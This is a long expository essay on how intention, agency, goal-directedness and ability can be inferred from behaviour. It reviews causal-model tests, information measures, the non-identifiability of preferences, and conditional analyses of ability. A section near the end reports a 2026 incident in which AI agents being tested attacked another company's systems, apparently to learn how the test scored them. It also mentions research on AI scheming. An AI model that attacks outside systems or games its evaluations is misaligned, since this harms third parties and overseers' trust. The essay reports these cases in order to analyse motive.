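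Their first example is a house where the weather and the heater both affect the room temperature, but neither affects the other. If nobody interferes, the weather and the heater should be statistically independent. But if the records show the heater coming on mainly in cold weather, either the causal model is wrong and the weather does affect the heater, or somebody has been adjusting the heater to keep the room warm.

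An ordinary intervention sets a variable to an arbitrary value. In what Compagno and Zennaro call an intentional intervention, the value depends on what would have happened to some effect of that variable if the agent had left the system alone. Someone who turns on the heater does so because the room would otherwise be cold. To represent this, they make two copies of the causal model, one without the agent and one with it. The copies share the same background factors, and together they form a structural final model. Their simulation uses these equations, apart from a negligible amount of noise:

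```
Without the agent            With the agent

W = 0 (cold) or 1 (warm)     W* = W
H = 0 (off) or 1 (on)        H* = 1 if T < 0.5, otherwise 0
T = W + H                    T* = W* + H*
```

The observer sees only the variables with stars. Without the agent, warm weather and a working heater each have a probability of 0.5, so there are four equally likely cases:

| Weather | Heater, without the agent | Temperature, without the agent | Heater, with the agent | Temperature, with the agent |
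|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | off | 0 | on | 1 |
| Cold | on | 1 | off | 0 |
| Warm | off | 1 | off | 1 |
| Warm | on | 2 | off | 1 |

With the agent, the heater is on in half of the cold cases and none of the warm ones. The weather affects the temperature there would have been, and the agent sets the heater according to that temperature. This creates a dependence between weather and heater that the model without an agent can't explain. Compagno and Zennaro generated 10,000 records for each situation, and a standard statistical test found the dependence only when the agent was present.

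In the table, the agent's rule switches the heater off when the weather is cold and the heater would have come on by itself, which leaves the room cold. A sensible agent would leave the heater alone. The test still detects the agent, and Compagno and Zennaro stress that, unlike Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, they don't assume agents are rational. But the example shows that the test detects an agent's influence on the data whether or not the agent achieves anything.

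They assume that the agent knows the true causal structure, because otherwise its forecast of the temperature may be wrong. They also assume that it acts much faster than the background factors change. If the weather turned warm after the forecast but before the agent flicked the switch, the two copies of the model would no longer share the same weather.

The observer also needs to be right about the causal structure. If the landlord had connected the heater to an outdoor thermometer, the records would show a similar dependence, and the correct response would be to add an arrow from the weather to the heater. We can't determine from the data alone whether to add an arrow or an agent, so the method is only as reliable as our reasons for trusting the original model.

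An agent can also escape detection. If it sets the heater at random, the heater remains independent of the weather, although it may be on more or less often than before. If the agent does what the system would have done anyway, nothing observable changes. Compagno and Zennaro compare this with a puzzle that Wittgenstein and Anscombe discussed, about how an anaesthetised arm falling differs from a person lowering an arm at the same speed.

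### Why do people smoke?

An observer who knows that an agent is acting may still not know which effect it seeks. In Compagno and Zennaro's other example, smoking causes both pleasure and tar deposits in the lungs. Because the two effects occur together, an observer can't tell which one people smoke for just by watching them. An experimenter can find out by removing one effect at a time. If people keep smoking when cigarettes no longer leave tar but stop when cigarettes no longer give pleasure, they smoke for the pleasure.

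This resembles Duff's failure test. Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the experimenter would instead give smokers the same pleasure from something else. Someone who smokes only for pleasure should quit after either change.

Compagno and Zennaro simulated the experiment with these equations, where each noise term averages 0:

```
pleasure  P = 1 + 0.5 × S + noise
damage    D = 0.3 × S + noise
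the agent smokes if P, without its intervention, exceeds 1
```

Under these equations, the agent smokes about 60 per cent of the time. Setting the damage to 0 doesn't change this, but setting the pleasure to 0 stops the smoking altogether. The experiment correctly identifies pleasure as the variable the agent responds to.

However, the agent's rule is strange. In the heater example, the agent acts when the room would otherwise be too cold, but here the agent smokes when its pleasure would be high even if it didn't intervene. If its pleasure were guaranteed to be high, it would smoke all the time, even though someone who smoked for pleasure would then have no reason to. We could instead interpret P as how pleasant the person finds cigarettes. The rule would then make sense, but P would no longer be an outcome of smoking.

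A related difficulty arises with real smokers, many of whom enjoy smoking but worry about their lungs, and would smoke more if cigarettes left no tar. A test that checks only whether behaviour changes when an effect changes would list lung damage, as well as enjoyment, among the things they smoke for. An experimenter can correct this by checking the direction of the change, because someone who wanted the damage would smoke less if it were removed, whereas someone deterred by it would smoke more. In proving their method, Compagno and Zennaro consider only whether behaviour changes, so an experimenter would need to add this comparison.

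Both examples are simulations with three variables. The simplest procedure is to test every combination of an action's effects, which Compagno and Zennaro acknowledge quickly becomes impractical for larger systems. They leave open how to discover intentions from records alone, without experiments.

### Five measures of intentional action

The methods so far ask whether an agent sought a particular outcome. Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, in *The structure of intentional action*, ask how far an action was intentional at all, and leave the content of the goal mostly open. They want a definition that applies equally to people, animals and machines, so they avoid mental states and use only a record of events and the actions that followed them. Drawing on neuroscience, they select five features:

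- conflict: the situation leaves several responses open;
- cognitive control: the agent acts as it does despite distractions;
- memory: past actions carry information about the present one;
- endogeny: no single outside event fully predicts the action;
- pattern complexity: the action depends on a complex pattern of events rather than a single stimulus.

They measure these with information theory, which expresses uncertainty in bits. One bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Conflict is the uncertainty that remains about the next action A once we know the present events E:

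```
conflict = H(A | E) = − sum over all a and e of
                        p(a, e) × log2 p(a | e)
```

If a driver always brakes at a red light and never at a green one, we can predict exactly what she will do from the light, and the conflict is 0. If she is equally likely to turn left or right at a junction whatever the circumstances, the conflict is 1 bit.

For cognitive control, Pandžić and colleagues look for events that made the action less likely than usual, even though the agent performed it anyway. They call this quantity misinformation, because someone who relied on those events would have predicted the action less well:

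```
misinformation = − sum of log2 [ p(a | e) / p(a) ],

over those events e for which p(a | e) < p(a)
```

One of their examples is a person who notices a 20-dollar bill on the way to work. Suppose she keeps walking 80 per cent of the time overall, but only 20 per cent of the time when there is money on the ground. If she walks past the bill, the misinformation is −log2(0.2/0.8) = 2 bits. Ignoring a more tempting distraction gives a higher score.

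No single feature is enough to infer an intention. Pandžić and colleagues imagine an agent that throws a die to choose among its actions. With six actions, the conflict is log2 6, or about 2.6 bits, the highest possible score. But events don't make any action more or less likely, so the misinformation is 0. Past throws don't help to predict the next one, so memory is also 0. The agent hasn't intended the particular action that the die selects, unless it has a higher-level intention to be surprised.

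High scores on two features aren't enough to show intention either. A metronome swings left and right whatever happens in the room. We can't predict its next swing from events in the room, so conflict is 1 bit. We can predict it exactly from the previous swing, so memory is also 1 bit. Both are the highest scores possible with two actions, yet the metronome intends nothing. Its misinformation is 0, because nothing in the room ever makes a swing less likely. Whether we can infer intention therefore depends on how we combine the measures, and on whether the record contains enough distractions to show that the agent resists them.

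The measures also assume that the probabilities linking events and actions stay the same throughout the record. This assumption fails if someone changes her mind halfway through and starts walking to a different office. Bratman's planning agents break it whenever they adopt a new intention. A long record may therefore reflect several intentions, while a short one gives poor estimates of the probabilities.

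### What each method needs

The two men at the pump make a useful comparison, because they do exactly the same thing and differ only in what they want.

| Method | What the observer uses | What she computes | Main assumptions | Evidence so far | Does it separate the conspirator from the hired man? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural intention (Ward and colleagues) | Responses to guaranteed outcomes | Whether the policy changes | The agent responds optimally to every intervention | Game-playing agents and GPT-4 prompts | Yes, if she guarantees the deaths |
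| Intention quotient (Cano Córdoba and colleagues) | The complete policy and a model of the surroundings | How close the agent comes to the highest possible probability | The model is accurate | Three handmade driving policies | Only with scenarios that offer another way to earn the wage |
| Structural final models (Compagno and Zennaro) | Records, a known causal structure and sometimes experiments | Unexplained dependences, and responses to removed effects | The agent knows the causal structure and acts faster than the world changes | Two small simulations | Yes, if she makes the poison harmless |
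| Information measures (Pandžić and colleagues) | Records of events and actions | Five features of the action | The probabilities are stable | A blueprint for a definition | No, since they don't identify what an action is for |

To tell the men's intentions apart, the observer has to change something that only one of them cares about and see who stops pumping. She can't do that once the household is dead. If a program had been working the pump, she could still test it by running a copy in the changed situation, provided the copy behaved there as the original would have.

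## Could the same behaviour fit other intentions, or no agent at all?

Suppose an observer tests a copy of the pump program until she knows its complete policy and can predict everything it will do. She still can't infer its preferences, because a policy depends on both an agent's preferences and how it turns them into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that neither can be determined from the policy alone.

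### One policy, several explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann explain a policy by a set of utilities and a planner. The utilities here are numbers, one for each action in each situation. The planner is a rule that takes any set of utilities and returns a policy, and it can be perfectly rational, slightly careless or absurd.

Suppose the dental patient books an appointment whenever her tooth aches and cancels on the morning of the appointment. Most people would say that she wants the filling but loses her nerve. Three other explanations fit her policy equally well:

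| Explanation | Utility of booking when it aches, and of cancelling on the day | Utility of doing anything else | How she chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect pursuer of a goal | 1 | 0 | She takes the action with the highest utility |
| Perfect avoider of the opposite goal | −1 | 0 | She takes the action with the lowest utility |
| Fixed rule with no goal | 0 | 0 | She books and cancels whatever the utilities are |

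All three predict the same actions in every situation, so we can't tell which is right by watching her for longer. The fixed rule also gives the general theorem that, for any policy and any utilities, some planner turns those utilities into that policy. That planner simply ignores the utilities and returns the policy.

Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities, such as the fact that doubling all of an agent's utilities doesn't change its preferences. If we know that an agent chooses optimally, we can narrow down what it wants by watching it in enough different environments. The behavioural test of intention relied on this kind of assumption. If we also have to learn how well the agent chooses, watching it in more environments may not help.

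The first two rows make the same predictions about the woman, since maximising some numbers and minimising their negatives are the same instruction. The choice between them matters if someone else acts on the utilities. An assistant that tried to maximise the utilities in the second row would discourage her from booking and, if she had booked anyway, take her to the dentist. Nor is there a policy that would be safe whatever her utilities are. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues about regret, which is how far a policy falls short of the best one available. Whatever the assistant does, there are utilities under which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

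### Why the simplest explanation doesn't help

When several explanations fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, and show that choosing the simplest explanation doesn't favour the sensible one.

Suppose the sensible explanation of the dental patient takes 1,000 bits. Since it contains her utilities and her planner, a program can apply the planner to the utilities and compute her policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table, for example by giving 1 to whatever action the policy selects and then choosing the action with the highest number. If these instructions take 50 bits, none of the three explanations is longer than 1,050 bits. The same argument works whichever explanation we start from, including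 the shortest, so all three are always close to the shortest possible length.

We can also reverse the sensible explanation without making it much longer. We change the sign of every utility and have the planner change the signs back before using them. The woman then wants her tooth left alone but plans as though she wanted it filled.

Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is considerably longer than the three in the table, because it has to record how strong each human bias is. In one experiment they cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A sensible explanation would have to include such details and settle disputed questions about what is rational. The conjecture is unproved, but the case against simplicity doesn't depend on it, because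 we can't use simplicity to work out what someone wants if it can't distinguish that from the exact opposite.

The length of a program depends on the programming language, and a language could be designed in which the sensible explanation is a single character. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore assume a language in which basic operations, such as changing a sign, take little code. Justifying the specially designed language would require the same assumption about what people want that simplicity was supposed to replace.

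People often agree about what others want, so Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share further assumptions, which the two call normative. Their theorem concerns only behaviour, and knowing where an agent came from may rule out some explanations. For example, it is hard to see how evolution could produce an animal that reliably did what it wanted least.

### Inverse planning

People seem to assume that others act fairly rationally. Chris Baker, Rebecca Saxe and Joshua Tenenbaum tested this in *Action Understanding as Inverse Planning* (2009). Their participants watched animations of a simple figure moving past obstacles towards one of several marked objects, and judged which object was its goal. The researchers compared these judgements with a model in which the figure tends to take efficient routes. The model calculates how probable the observed movements would be under each goal,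 then uses Bayes' rule to infer the probability of each goal.

Suppose there are two objects, equally likely to be the goal, and a step to the left has a probability of 0.8 if the figure wants the left one and 0.3 if it wants the right one. After two steps to the left, the probability that it wants the left one is:

```
      0.8 × 0.8
--------------------- = 0.64 / 0.73 = 0.88
0.8 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.3
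```

Models of this kind predicted people's judgements well, especially when they allowed the figure to change its goal on the way.

The assumption of rationality determines which goal the evidence supports. If we assume instead that the figure tends to avoid efficient routes, the two probabilities become 0.2 and 0.7, and the same two steps give a probability of 0.04/0.53 = 0.08 that it wants the left object. The experiments therefore don't contradict Armstrong and Mindermann. They help to show what people assume when they infer a goal from behaviour, but they can't show that the assumption is correct, because a figure in an animation has no goal.

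Assuming that people are rational apart from random slips can also lead to badly wrong conclusions. Suppose the model expects the dental patient to take her best option 80 per cent of the time. Five cancellations in a row are then 0.8⁵/0.2⁵ = 1,024 times as probable if she doesn't want the filling as if she does. Someone who knows about fear of dentists would not conclude that she doesn't want it. Armstrong and Mindermann describe work by Owain Evans and colleagues that builds particular biases into the planner, such as giving too much weight to the near future, and infers the biases and the preferences together. This helps with the biases the modeller has thought of.

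### Agent or device?

The fixed rule in the table raises a different possibility, that there is no goal to find. The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished three ways of predicting what a system will do. We can predict it from its physical make-up, which he called the physical stance, or from what somebody designed it to do, which he called the design stance. We can also take what he called the intentional stance, where we treat the system as a rational agent, work out what it ought to believe and want, and predict that it will act accordingly. He held that we are justified in ascribing beliefs and desires to a system when doing so helps us predict it.

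*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) discusses three of his examples. We gain nothing by saying that a falling stone wants to reach the ground, because we would still have to explain why it follows a parabola. We can describe a thermostat about equally well as a device that starts heating below a certain temperature or as an agent that wants to keep the room warm. AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, contains a network that reacts to each position without searching ahead. Describing the network as a device takes a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short and lets us predict a great deal.

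Orseau and colleagues turn the comparison into a calculation. They describe a device by a direct mapping from inputs to outputs, and an agent by a goal together with a tendency to choose the best actions for reaching it. They give the two hypotheses equal probability in advance, so that:

```
                               Pr(behaviour if agent)
Pr(agent, given behaviour) = --------------------------
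                             Pr(behaviour if agent) +
                             Pr(behaviour if device)
```

The test used a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The triangle was modelled either as a device, which reacts only to its last move and whatever is in front of it, or as an agent, which is trying to reach one of the balloons. When it ran in circles for 25 steps, its path was more than 250 million times more probable if it was a device than if it was an agent. When it went straight to the magenta balloon, its path was about 940 times more probable if it was an agent. It still counted as an agent when it took an inefficient route to the blue balloon, using 66 steps when 36 would have been enough.

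The result also depends on which hypotheses the observer allows. One triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. Its path looked more like a device's if agents had to keep a single goal, and more like an agent's if they could switch goals. Another triangle moved at random for 100 steps, and the method gave a probability of 0.92 that it was a device. But the method only compares the two hypotheses, so it can favour one even when both are poor. In this case, both predicted the path slightly worse than rolling a fair four-sided die would have.

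### Would it act differently if the world did?

Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) object in *Discovering Agents* that this comparison uses only what the system actually does. If a rock happens to be the right size to block a pipe, a method based on behaviour may mistake it for an agent that wants to stop the water. Kenton and colleagues ask what would happen if the pipe were wider. The rock would stay as it is, whereas an agent would change its policy if it learned that its actions had different effects.

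In their main example, a mouse starts in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right. The floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose to go with a probability of 0.75 and slips the other way with a probability of 0.25. The cheese is on the right with a probability of 0.9 and otherwise on the left. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are:

```
choosing right:  0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70
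choosing left:   0.25 × 0.9 + 0.75 × 0.1 = 0.30
```

If we usually put the cheese on the left instead, these chances swap, and a mouse that wants the cheese will start going left. The same happens if we leave the cheese where it usually is but make the ice so slippery that the mouse usually ends up on the side it didn't choose. In both cases, the mouse must be able to learn about the change, for instance by repeating the task many times.

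The test can also separate ends from means. Suppose we arrange for the mouse to get the cheese equally often wherever it ends up. If it then stops responding to changes in the ice, its position mattered only as a way of getting the cheese. Kenton and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, an algorithm using experiments like these correctly identifies which variables are decisions and which are utilities. These assumptions are demanding, because the experimenter must be able to change how every variable works and every agent must respond optimally to every change. The algorithm also merges agents that share the same utility, so it would count a robot and its owner as one agent if their utilities were identical.

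On this definition, a thermostat isn't an agent. If we replace the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn it on when the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so the thermostat and the process that created it are together an agent. The same is true of a trained program whose policy no longer changes. In an essay on agency and causation, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues treat adaptation as a matter of degree and speed. A person who is cold puts on a coat, while a species may evolve warmer fur over many generations.

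This test can rule out a rock, but Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem still applies. A mouse that hates cheese and always picks the option it likes least would respond to the changes in the same way as a mouse that likes cheese and chooses well. We can also still describe an adaptable mouse by a longer fixed rule, "go right if the cheese is usually on the right, otherwise go left". Kenton and colleagues in effect decide to count anything that follows such a rule as an agent, which is reasonable but not something the experiments prove.

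### How goal-directed is it?

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, measure how far the hypothesis of a goal helps to predict behaviour. For a given goal, they consider agents of every level of competence, from perfect to hopeless, and assume that each behaves as randomly as its level of success allows. They then find the one that best predicts the system's behaviour, and compare it with pure guesswork:

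```
goal-directedness = average log probability of the actions,
                        predicted from the best-fitting agent
                  − average log probability of the actions,
                        predicted by guessing at random
```

Suppose a mouse sees whether the cheese is on the left or the right, and moves towards it 80 per cent of the time. The best-fitting agent also moves towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, and the average log probability of its predictions is 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. Guessing at random gives ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's goal-directedness is −0.50 + 0.69 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0. A system also scores 0 for any goal that it can't affect.

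The score can be understood as the amount of evidence that success was not an accident. In a simulated world with a cliff and gusts of wind, MacDermott and colleagues enlarged the goal from one square to four. The best policy's score fell because more policies now did well, which made success weaker evidence of trying to reach the goal. When they let the method search for the goal that best fitted the policy's behaviour, the score stayed high because the policy always headed for the nearest squares.

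A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues point out that one could make its score negative, but only by assuming that agents do better than chance at getting what they want. The mouse in the table that always runs away violates that assumption.

The measure can't always separate means from ends either. The conspirator at the pump affects the household only through the water. MacDermott and colleagues prove that in such cases a system is at least as goal-directed towards the intermediate variable as towards the final one, if we allow any utilities over each. By this measure, the conspirator is at least as goal-directed towards filling the cistern as towards the deaths.

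The choice of variables matters even more. Any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score with respect to its own actions, since we can always say that it wanted to do exactly what it did. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring how goal-directed a language model is with respect to the text it produces would tell us little. A low score is also weak evidence against goal-directedness, because the system may be pursuing something that nobody measured. Two nearly identical policies can get very different scores if one early choice leads them into different surroundings. The experiments so far are small, so we don't know how well the measure works on large systems.

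### Does agency depend on a frame?

In both methods based on causal models, the verdict can depend on which variables the model includes. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue more generally in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that we can measure a system's agency only relative to a reference frame, a set of prior choices about how to describe the system. They adapt four properties of agency from Barandiaran and colleagues and argue that identifying each one requires such a choice.

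An agent must be an individual, with a boundary between itself and its surroundings, but we can usually draw that boundary in several places. Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which we may or may not count as part of the person, depending on what the person is doing. With a learning program, we might count its random number generator and whole neural network as part of the agent, or only the network's last few layers. Where we draw the boundary can affect which policy is optimal, and whether we attribute a test score to a model or to the software around it.

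An agent must also be the source of its actions, as a bird is when it flaps its wings but a wall is not when a wrecking ball knocks it down. Abel and colleagues rely on Kenton and colleagues for this, who accept that their algorithm's answer depends on which variables we include. For example, if we leave out a mouse's choice and record only where it ends up, the algorithm will identify its position as the decision.

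When discussing goals, Abel and colleagues use the same ambiguity as Armstrong and Mindermann. We can describe a thermostat stuck at 20 degrees as wanting the room to be at 20 degrees, and even a rock as wanting to convince everyone that it is a rock. We need a further principle, such as Dennett's test of usefulness, to dismiss such goals as meaningless.

Finally, an agent must adapt what it does in pursuit of its goals. Whether a program with a fixed policy adapts depends on which changes we count, because it does different things in different situations but always does the same thing in the same situation.

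Abel and colleagues say that their argument is philosophical, and leave a precise definition of a frame and a formal proof to later work. The argument's four parts aren't equally strong. Choosing a boundary may only mean choosing which system to ask about, much as we must say whether we are weighing a suitcase with or without its contents. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply, and their case also rests on the other three properties. Much of the disagreement about adaptation seems to disappear once we say what the system is supposed to adapt to. The argument about goals is the hardest to answer, because even a complete record of behaviour leaves the choice of goal open.

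We have to make these choices, but it doesn't follow that they are arbitrary, as Abel and colleagues say they are. A passenger's speed depends on whether we measure it relative to the train or the ground, but the reading on the train's speedometer is the same in either frame. Some descriptions of a system are also better than others. Kenton and colleagues advise choosing variables that we know how to measure and change, and that can vary independently of one another. Abel and colleagues themselves suggest preferring frames that predict and explain well. MacDermott and colleagues write that if Mr Jones's sprinkler breaks, he has no agency in a model that contains only the sprinkler and the grass, though he can still walk around his garden. We should conclude that the model is too small to answer questions about Mr Jones.

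### Looking inside the system

In *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency*, Kagan, Earp and colleagues (2025) object that frame-dependence makes agency a property of the observer's perspective and not of the system. They also distrust behaviour as evidence of agency, since systems that work quite differently inside can behave alike. They divide systems into those that react to each input without memory, those that have a memory but process inputs by a fixed rule, and those that change the rule itself as a consequence of their own activity. They hold that only systems of the third kind can be agents, though not all of them are.

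This gives an experimenter something to measure, but the experimenter still has to choose how to describe the system. We can say that a program that learns changes the rule it uses to respond to inputs. If we count its adjustable numbers as part of its memory, we can also say that it follows one fixed rule for updating that memory and responding. Kagan and colleagues would then need to explain why the first description is right.

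Ohmura, Carr and Kuniyoshi (2026), in *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency*, similarly object to the intentional stance because predicting behaviour isn't the same as finding its cause. They want a mechanism inside the system that starts an act. In their model, states such as beliefs and desires follow their own laws and steer the physical parts by feedback. López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, note that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell all tend to return to certain states, so something isn't an agent just because it seems to an observer to prefer a particular state. People set the thermostat's target, whereas a cell's norms come from its own activity of maintaining itself. On their view, an agent also adjusts how it interacts with its surroundings in anticipation of possible futures.

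Evidence about mechanisms can help where behaviour is ambiguous. If we found that a program predicts the outcomes of several actions, ranks the actions and takes the top one, we would have good reason to reject the idea that it follows a fixed list of responses. But we still have to decide which mechanisms matter for agency, and these three proposals use different ones.

### Motive in a real incident

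In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing attacked the systems of another company, Hugging Face. In August, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. It concluded that the agents seemed mainly to want to understand how the test scored them, not to steal the answers.

As the title indicates, METR considered the agents' reasoning and their dealings with one another as well as their actions. This is richer evidence than behaviour alone, because an agent that writes down why it is acting gives an answer to Anscombe's question "Why?". But that answer may not describe what led to the action. The two motives are also hard to separate, since knowing how a test is scored and knowing its answers can both help an agent get a higher score. An experimenter could try to separate them by running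 copies of the agents in a safe simulation, giving some the scoring rules and others the answers, and seeing which copies lost interest.

In *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025), Christopher Summerfield and colleagues criticise the habit of reading intentions into striking episodes. They compare research on whether AI systems scheme (secretly pursue goals their developers didn't want) with 1970s attempts to teach apes language. They argue that the ape researchers attributed human traits to the animals too readily, relied too much on anecdotes and lacked a clear theory of what they were testing. In the best-known anecdote, a chimpanzee called Washoe saw a swan and signed "water" and then "bird". She may have invented a name for the swan, or she may have signed separately for the water and the bird.

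To choose between these explanations, we would need to know how often Washoe combined signs in ways that made no sense, and what she signed when the bird was on dry land. Similarly, to interpret a memorable transcript from an AI agent, we would need to know how many transcripts were unremarkable and what the agent does when the supposed motive is absent. This criticism is about the agents' motives, and it can still be clear whether they did harm.

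## Why does a measure of intelligence assume that the subject is trying?

An observer who misjudges what an agent wants may also misjudge what it can do. In a forum exchange titled *Intelligence measures an agent’s ability to achieve goals in a wide range*, one participant mentions a child who completes Raven's Progressive Matrices with no particular interest in doing so. In this test, people pick the missing piece of a pattern. If the child scores badly, she may have been unable to find the missing pieces or may not have looked for them. Her score is good evidence of her intelligence only if she was trying to get the answers right.

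Many definitions of intelligence refer to goals, so the same question arises for them. The computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter list some 70 definitions in *A collection of definitions of intelligence* (2007). Their own, from *A Universal Measure of Intelligence for Artificial Agents* (2005), is that intelligence measures "an agent's general ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

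### Reward as the goal

In *Universal Intelligence* (2007), Legg and Hutter turn this definition into a formula. They describe an agent by its policy, and an environment as anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards. The score of a policy p is:

```
score of p = sum over environments e of
             2^(−K(e)) × V(p, e)
```

K(e) is the length in bits of the shortest program that computes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. V(p, e) is the policy's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The sum covers every computable environment whose total reward can't exceed 1.

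Suppose the shortest programs for two environments are 3 and 5 bits long, which gives the environments weights of 1/8 and 1/32. (Real programs would be much longer.) In both, the agent repeatedly chooses between two buttons, and only one earns a reward. The rule for finding that button is more complicated in the second environment.

| Policy | Reward in the simple environment | Reward in the complicated one | Contribution to the score |
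|---|---|---|---|
| Learner A | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.8/8 + 0.4/32 = 0.113 |
| Learner B | 0.6 | 1 | 0.6/8 + 1/32 = 0.106 |
| Guesser | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5/8 + 0.5/32 = 0.078 |
| Avoider | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Learner A scores higher than learner B, although B has mastered the complicated rule. With equal weights, B would win by 1.6 to 1.2. Legg and Hutter justify their weights by Occam's razor, the preference for simpler explanations. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports their idea of judging intelligence by how well a system decides in many environments, but rejects the appeal to Occam's razor. The weights also make testing harder, because no program can compute K for every environment and testers can therefore only approximate the score. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) acknowledge that building a test from it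 isn't straightforward.

The avoider in the last row works out which button earns the reward and always presses the other one. It has to know as much as a perfect player, yet it scores lower than the guesser, who knows nothing. Adding environments doesn't raise the avoider's score, because if we swapped the rewards, it would switch buttons and still earn nothing. A system with an unrelated goal, such as making the buttons click in a rhythm, earns rewards only when its goal happens to require the right button.

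The formula contains a policy and a reward but no intention. Legg and Hutter assume that the agent is pursuing the reward, which, as another participant in the forum exchange observes, puts the goal in the environment. That makes sense for a program designed to pursue whatever reward it receives. It makes less sense for the child with the puzzles, because her "reward" is only the tester's count of right answers, which she may not care about. A low score on this measure shows a lack of intelligence only if the subject has adopted the tester's goals.

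### Would she succeed if she tried?

Philosophers have long had a way to separate someone who can't do a thing from someone who doesn't care to. In *The Conditional Analysis of the Agentive Modals* (Kittle, 2023), Simon Kittle traces it from David Hume to G. E. Moore, who proposed in 1912 that a person can do something if she would do it were she to choose to. Others pointed out that people do some things without choosing first, and sometimes choose and fail even though they are able. Most defenders of the idea therefore settled on trying:

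```
She can do X  =  if she tried to do X, she would do X
```

This conditional analysis gives the right answer for a bored child who would solve the puzzles if she tried, and for the avoider, provided it would press the right button if it tried.

Keith Lehrer published the best-known objection in 1968, and Roderick Chisholm made a similar one. Someone offers a man a bowl of red sweets. He has a pathological aversion to them and can't bring himself to try to take one. If he did try, he would succeed. The conditional is true, so the analysis implies that he can take one, but he can't. An exam candidate who panics too badly to start writing is in a similar position, even if she would pass once she started.

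Chisholm's own repair added a second condition, that nothing already guarantees that the person won't try. Kittle shows that the two conditions together are still too weak. Kasumi has been entered in a prize draw without knowing it, and there is a 0.01 per cent chance that someone will ring her at 1.05 to say that she has won a car. If she gave her details at 1.06, she would get the car, and nothing guarantees that she won't give them. But before the phone rings, she doesn't have the power to claim the car.

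Matthew Mandelkern, Ginger Schultheis and David Boylan tried another repair in *Agentive Modals* (2017). They noticed that people can sometimes do a thing only by trying to do something else. Mandelkern (2024), in *Chance, Ability, and Control*, gives the example of a lift whose wires are crossed, so that the button for the second floor leads to the third and the other way round. A visitor who tries to go to the second floor will end up on the third. She is still able to reach the second floor, because she would get there if she tried to go to the third. Their analysis is:

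```
She can do X  =  some action is practically available to her,
                 and if she tried to do that action,
                 she would do X
```

An action is practically available to someone, roughly, if they could reasonably decide on it given what they want. If a man is so afraid of red sweets that he can't even consider taking one, no suitable action is available to him, and the analysis implies that he can't take a red sweet.

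Kittle replies that people can have phobias without realising it. The man might consider the sweets, decide to take one, and only then find that he can't try. The action was available to him in the sense defined, so the analysis again implies that he can take a sweet. More generally, philosophers who analyse ability this way usually hold that trying is just acting with a certain aim. Asking whether the man can try is then the same as asking whether he can act, which is what they set out to explain. The counterexamples return unless the added condition specifies when someone can try, but a condition that does so is already an account of ability, and the conditional adds nothing to it.

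This seems a serious problem for anyone who wants to define ability. It matters less to a tester, who only needs to find out which of a subject's answers came from an attempt. But the man with the phobia is a problem for the tester too, because a subject that never tries provides no attempts to examine.

### Ability as a rate of success

Jaster (2020), in *Agents’ Abilities*, replaces the single conditional with a proportion. On her view, an agent has the ability to do something if she does it in a sufficiently high proportion of the relevant possible situations in which she intends to do it. Jaster calls this proportion the modal success rate. Like Shepherd's measure of control, it covers possible attempts as well as actual ones. A darts player's track record, by contrast, covers only her actual throws, so it can mislead after a run of good or bad luck.

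Jaster chooses intention over wanting and trying. Wanting is too weak, because someone who wants to go dancing may want to sleep even more, and staying in bed doesn't show whether she can dance. Trying is too strong, because many philosophers count it as an action. We would then have to explain the ability to try, presumably as success in enough of the situations in which she tries to try, and so on without end. Jaster means an intention to act straight away, since people may abandon plans for next week even though they could carry them out.

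Jaster's view also deals with subjects who can't form the intention. In her example, Betty is in a coma. Betty would raise her arm if she intended to, because she would then be awake. But if we consider only situations in which she is in the coma, she never intends to raise it. Her success rate is then zero divided by zero, which is undefined, so it can't be high enough. The same applies to the man with the phobia if it stops him from intending to take a sweet. If he forms the intention and his hand won't move, those situations count as failures and his rate is 0. Jaster therefore gets the right answer in Kittle's version of the case as well.

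All this depends on which facts we keep fixed. If we keep the child's boredom fixed, as we did Betty's coma, there may be no situations in which she intends to solve the puzzles, and we would have to conclude that she can't solve them. We normally let boredom vary, because a small prize might overcome it. Jaster leaves such choices to the context in which someone ascribes the ability. This matches how people talk, but it means we can't tell from her definition alone whether a subject is unable or merely unwilling.

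Success can also be better or worse. Jaster therefore sketches a rate that combines reliability, R, with the average quality of the performances, A:

```
success rate = m × R + n × A
```

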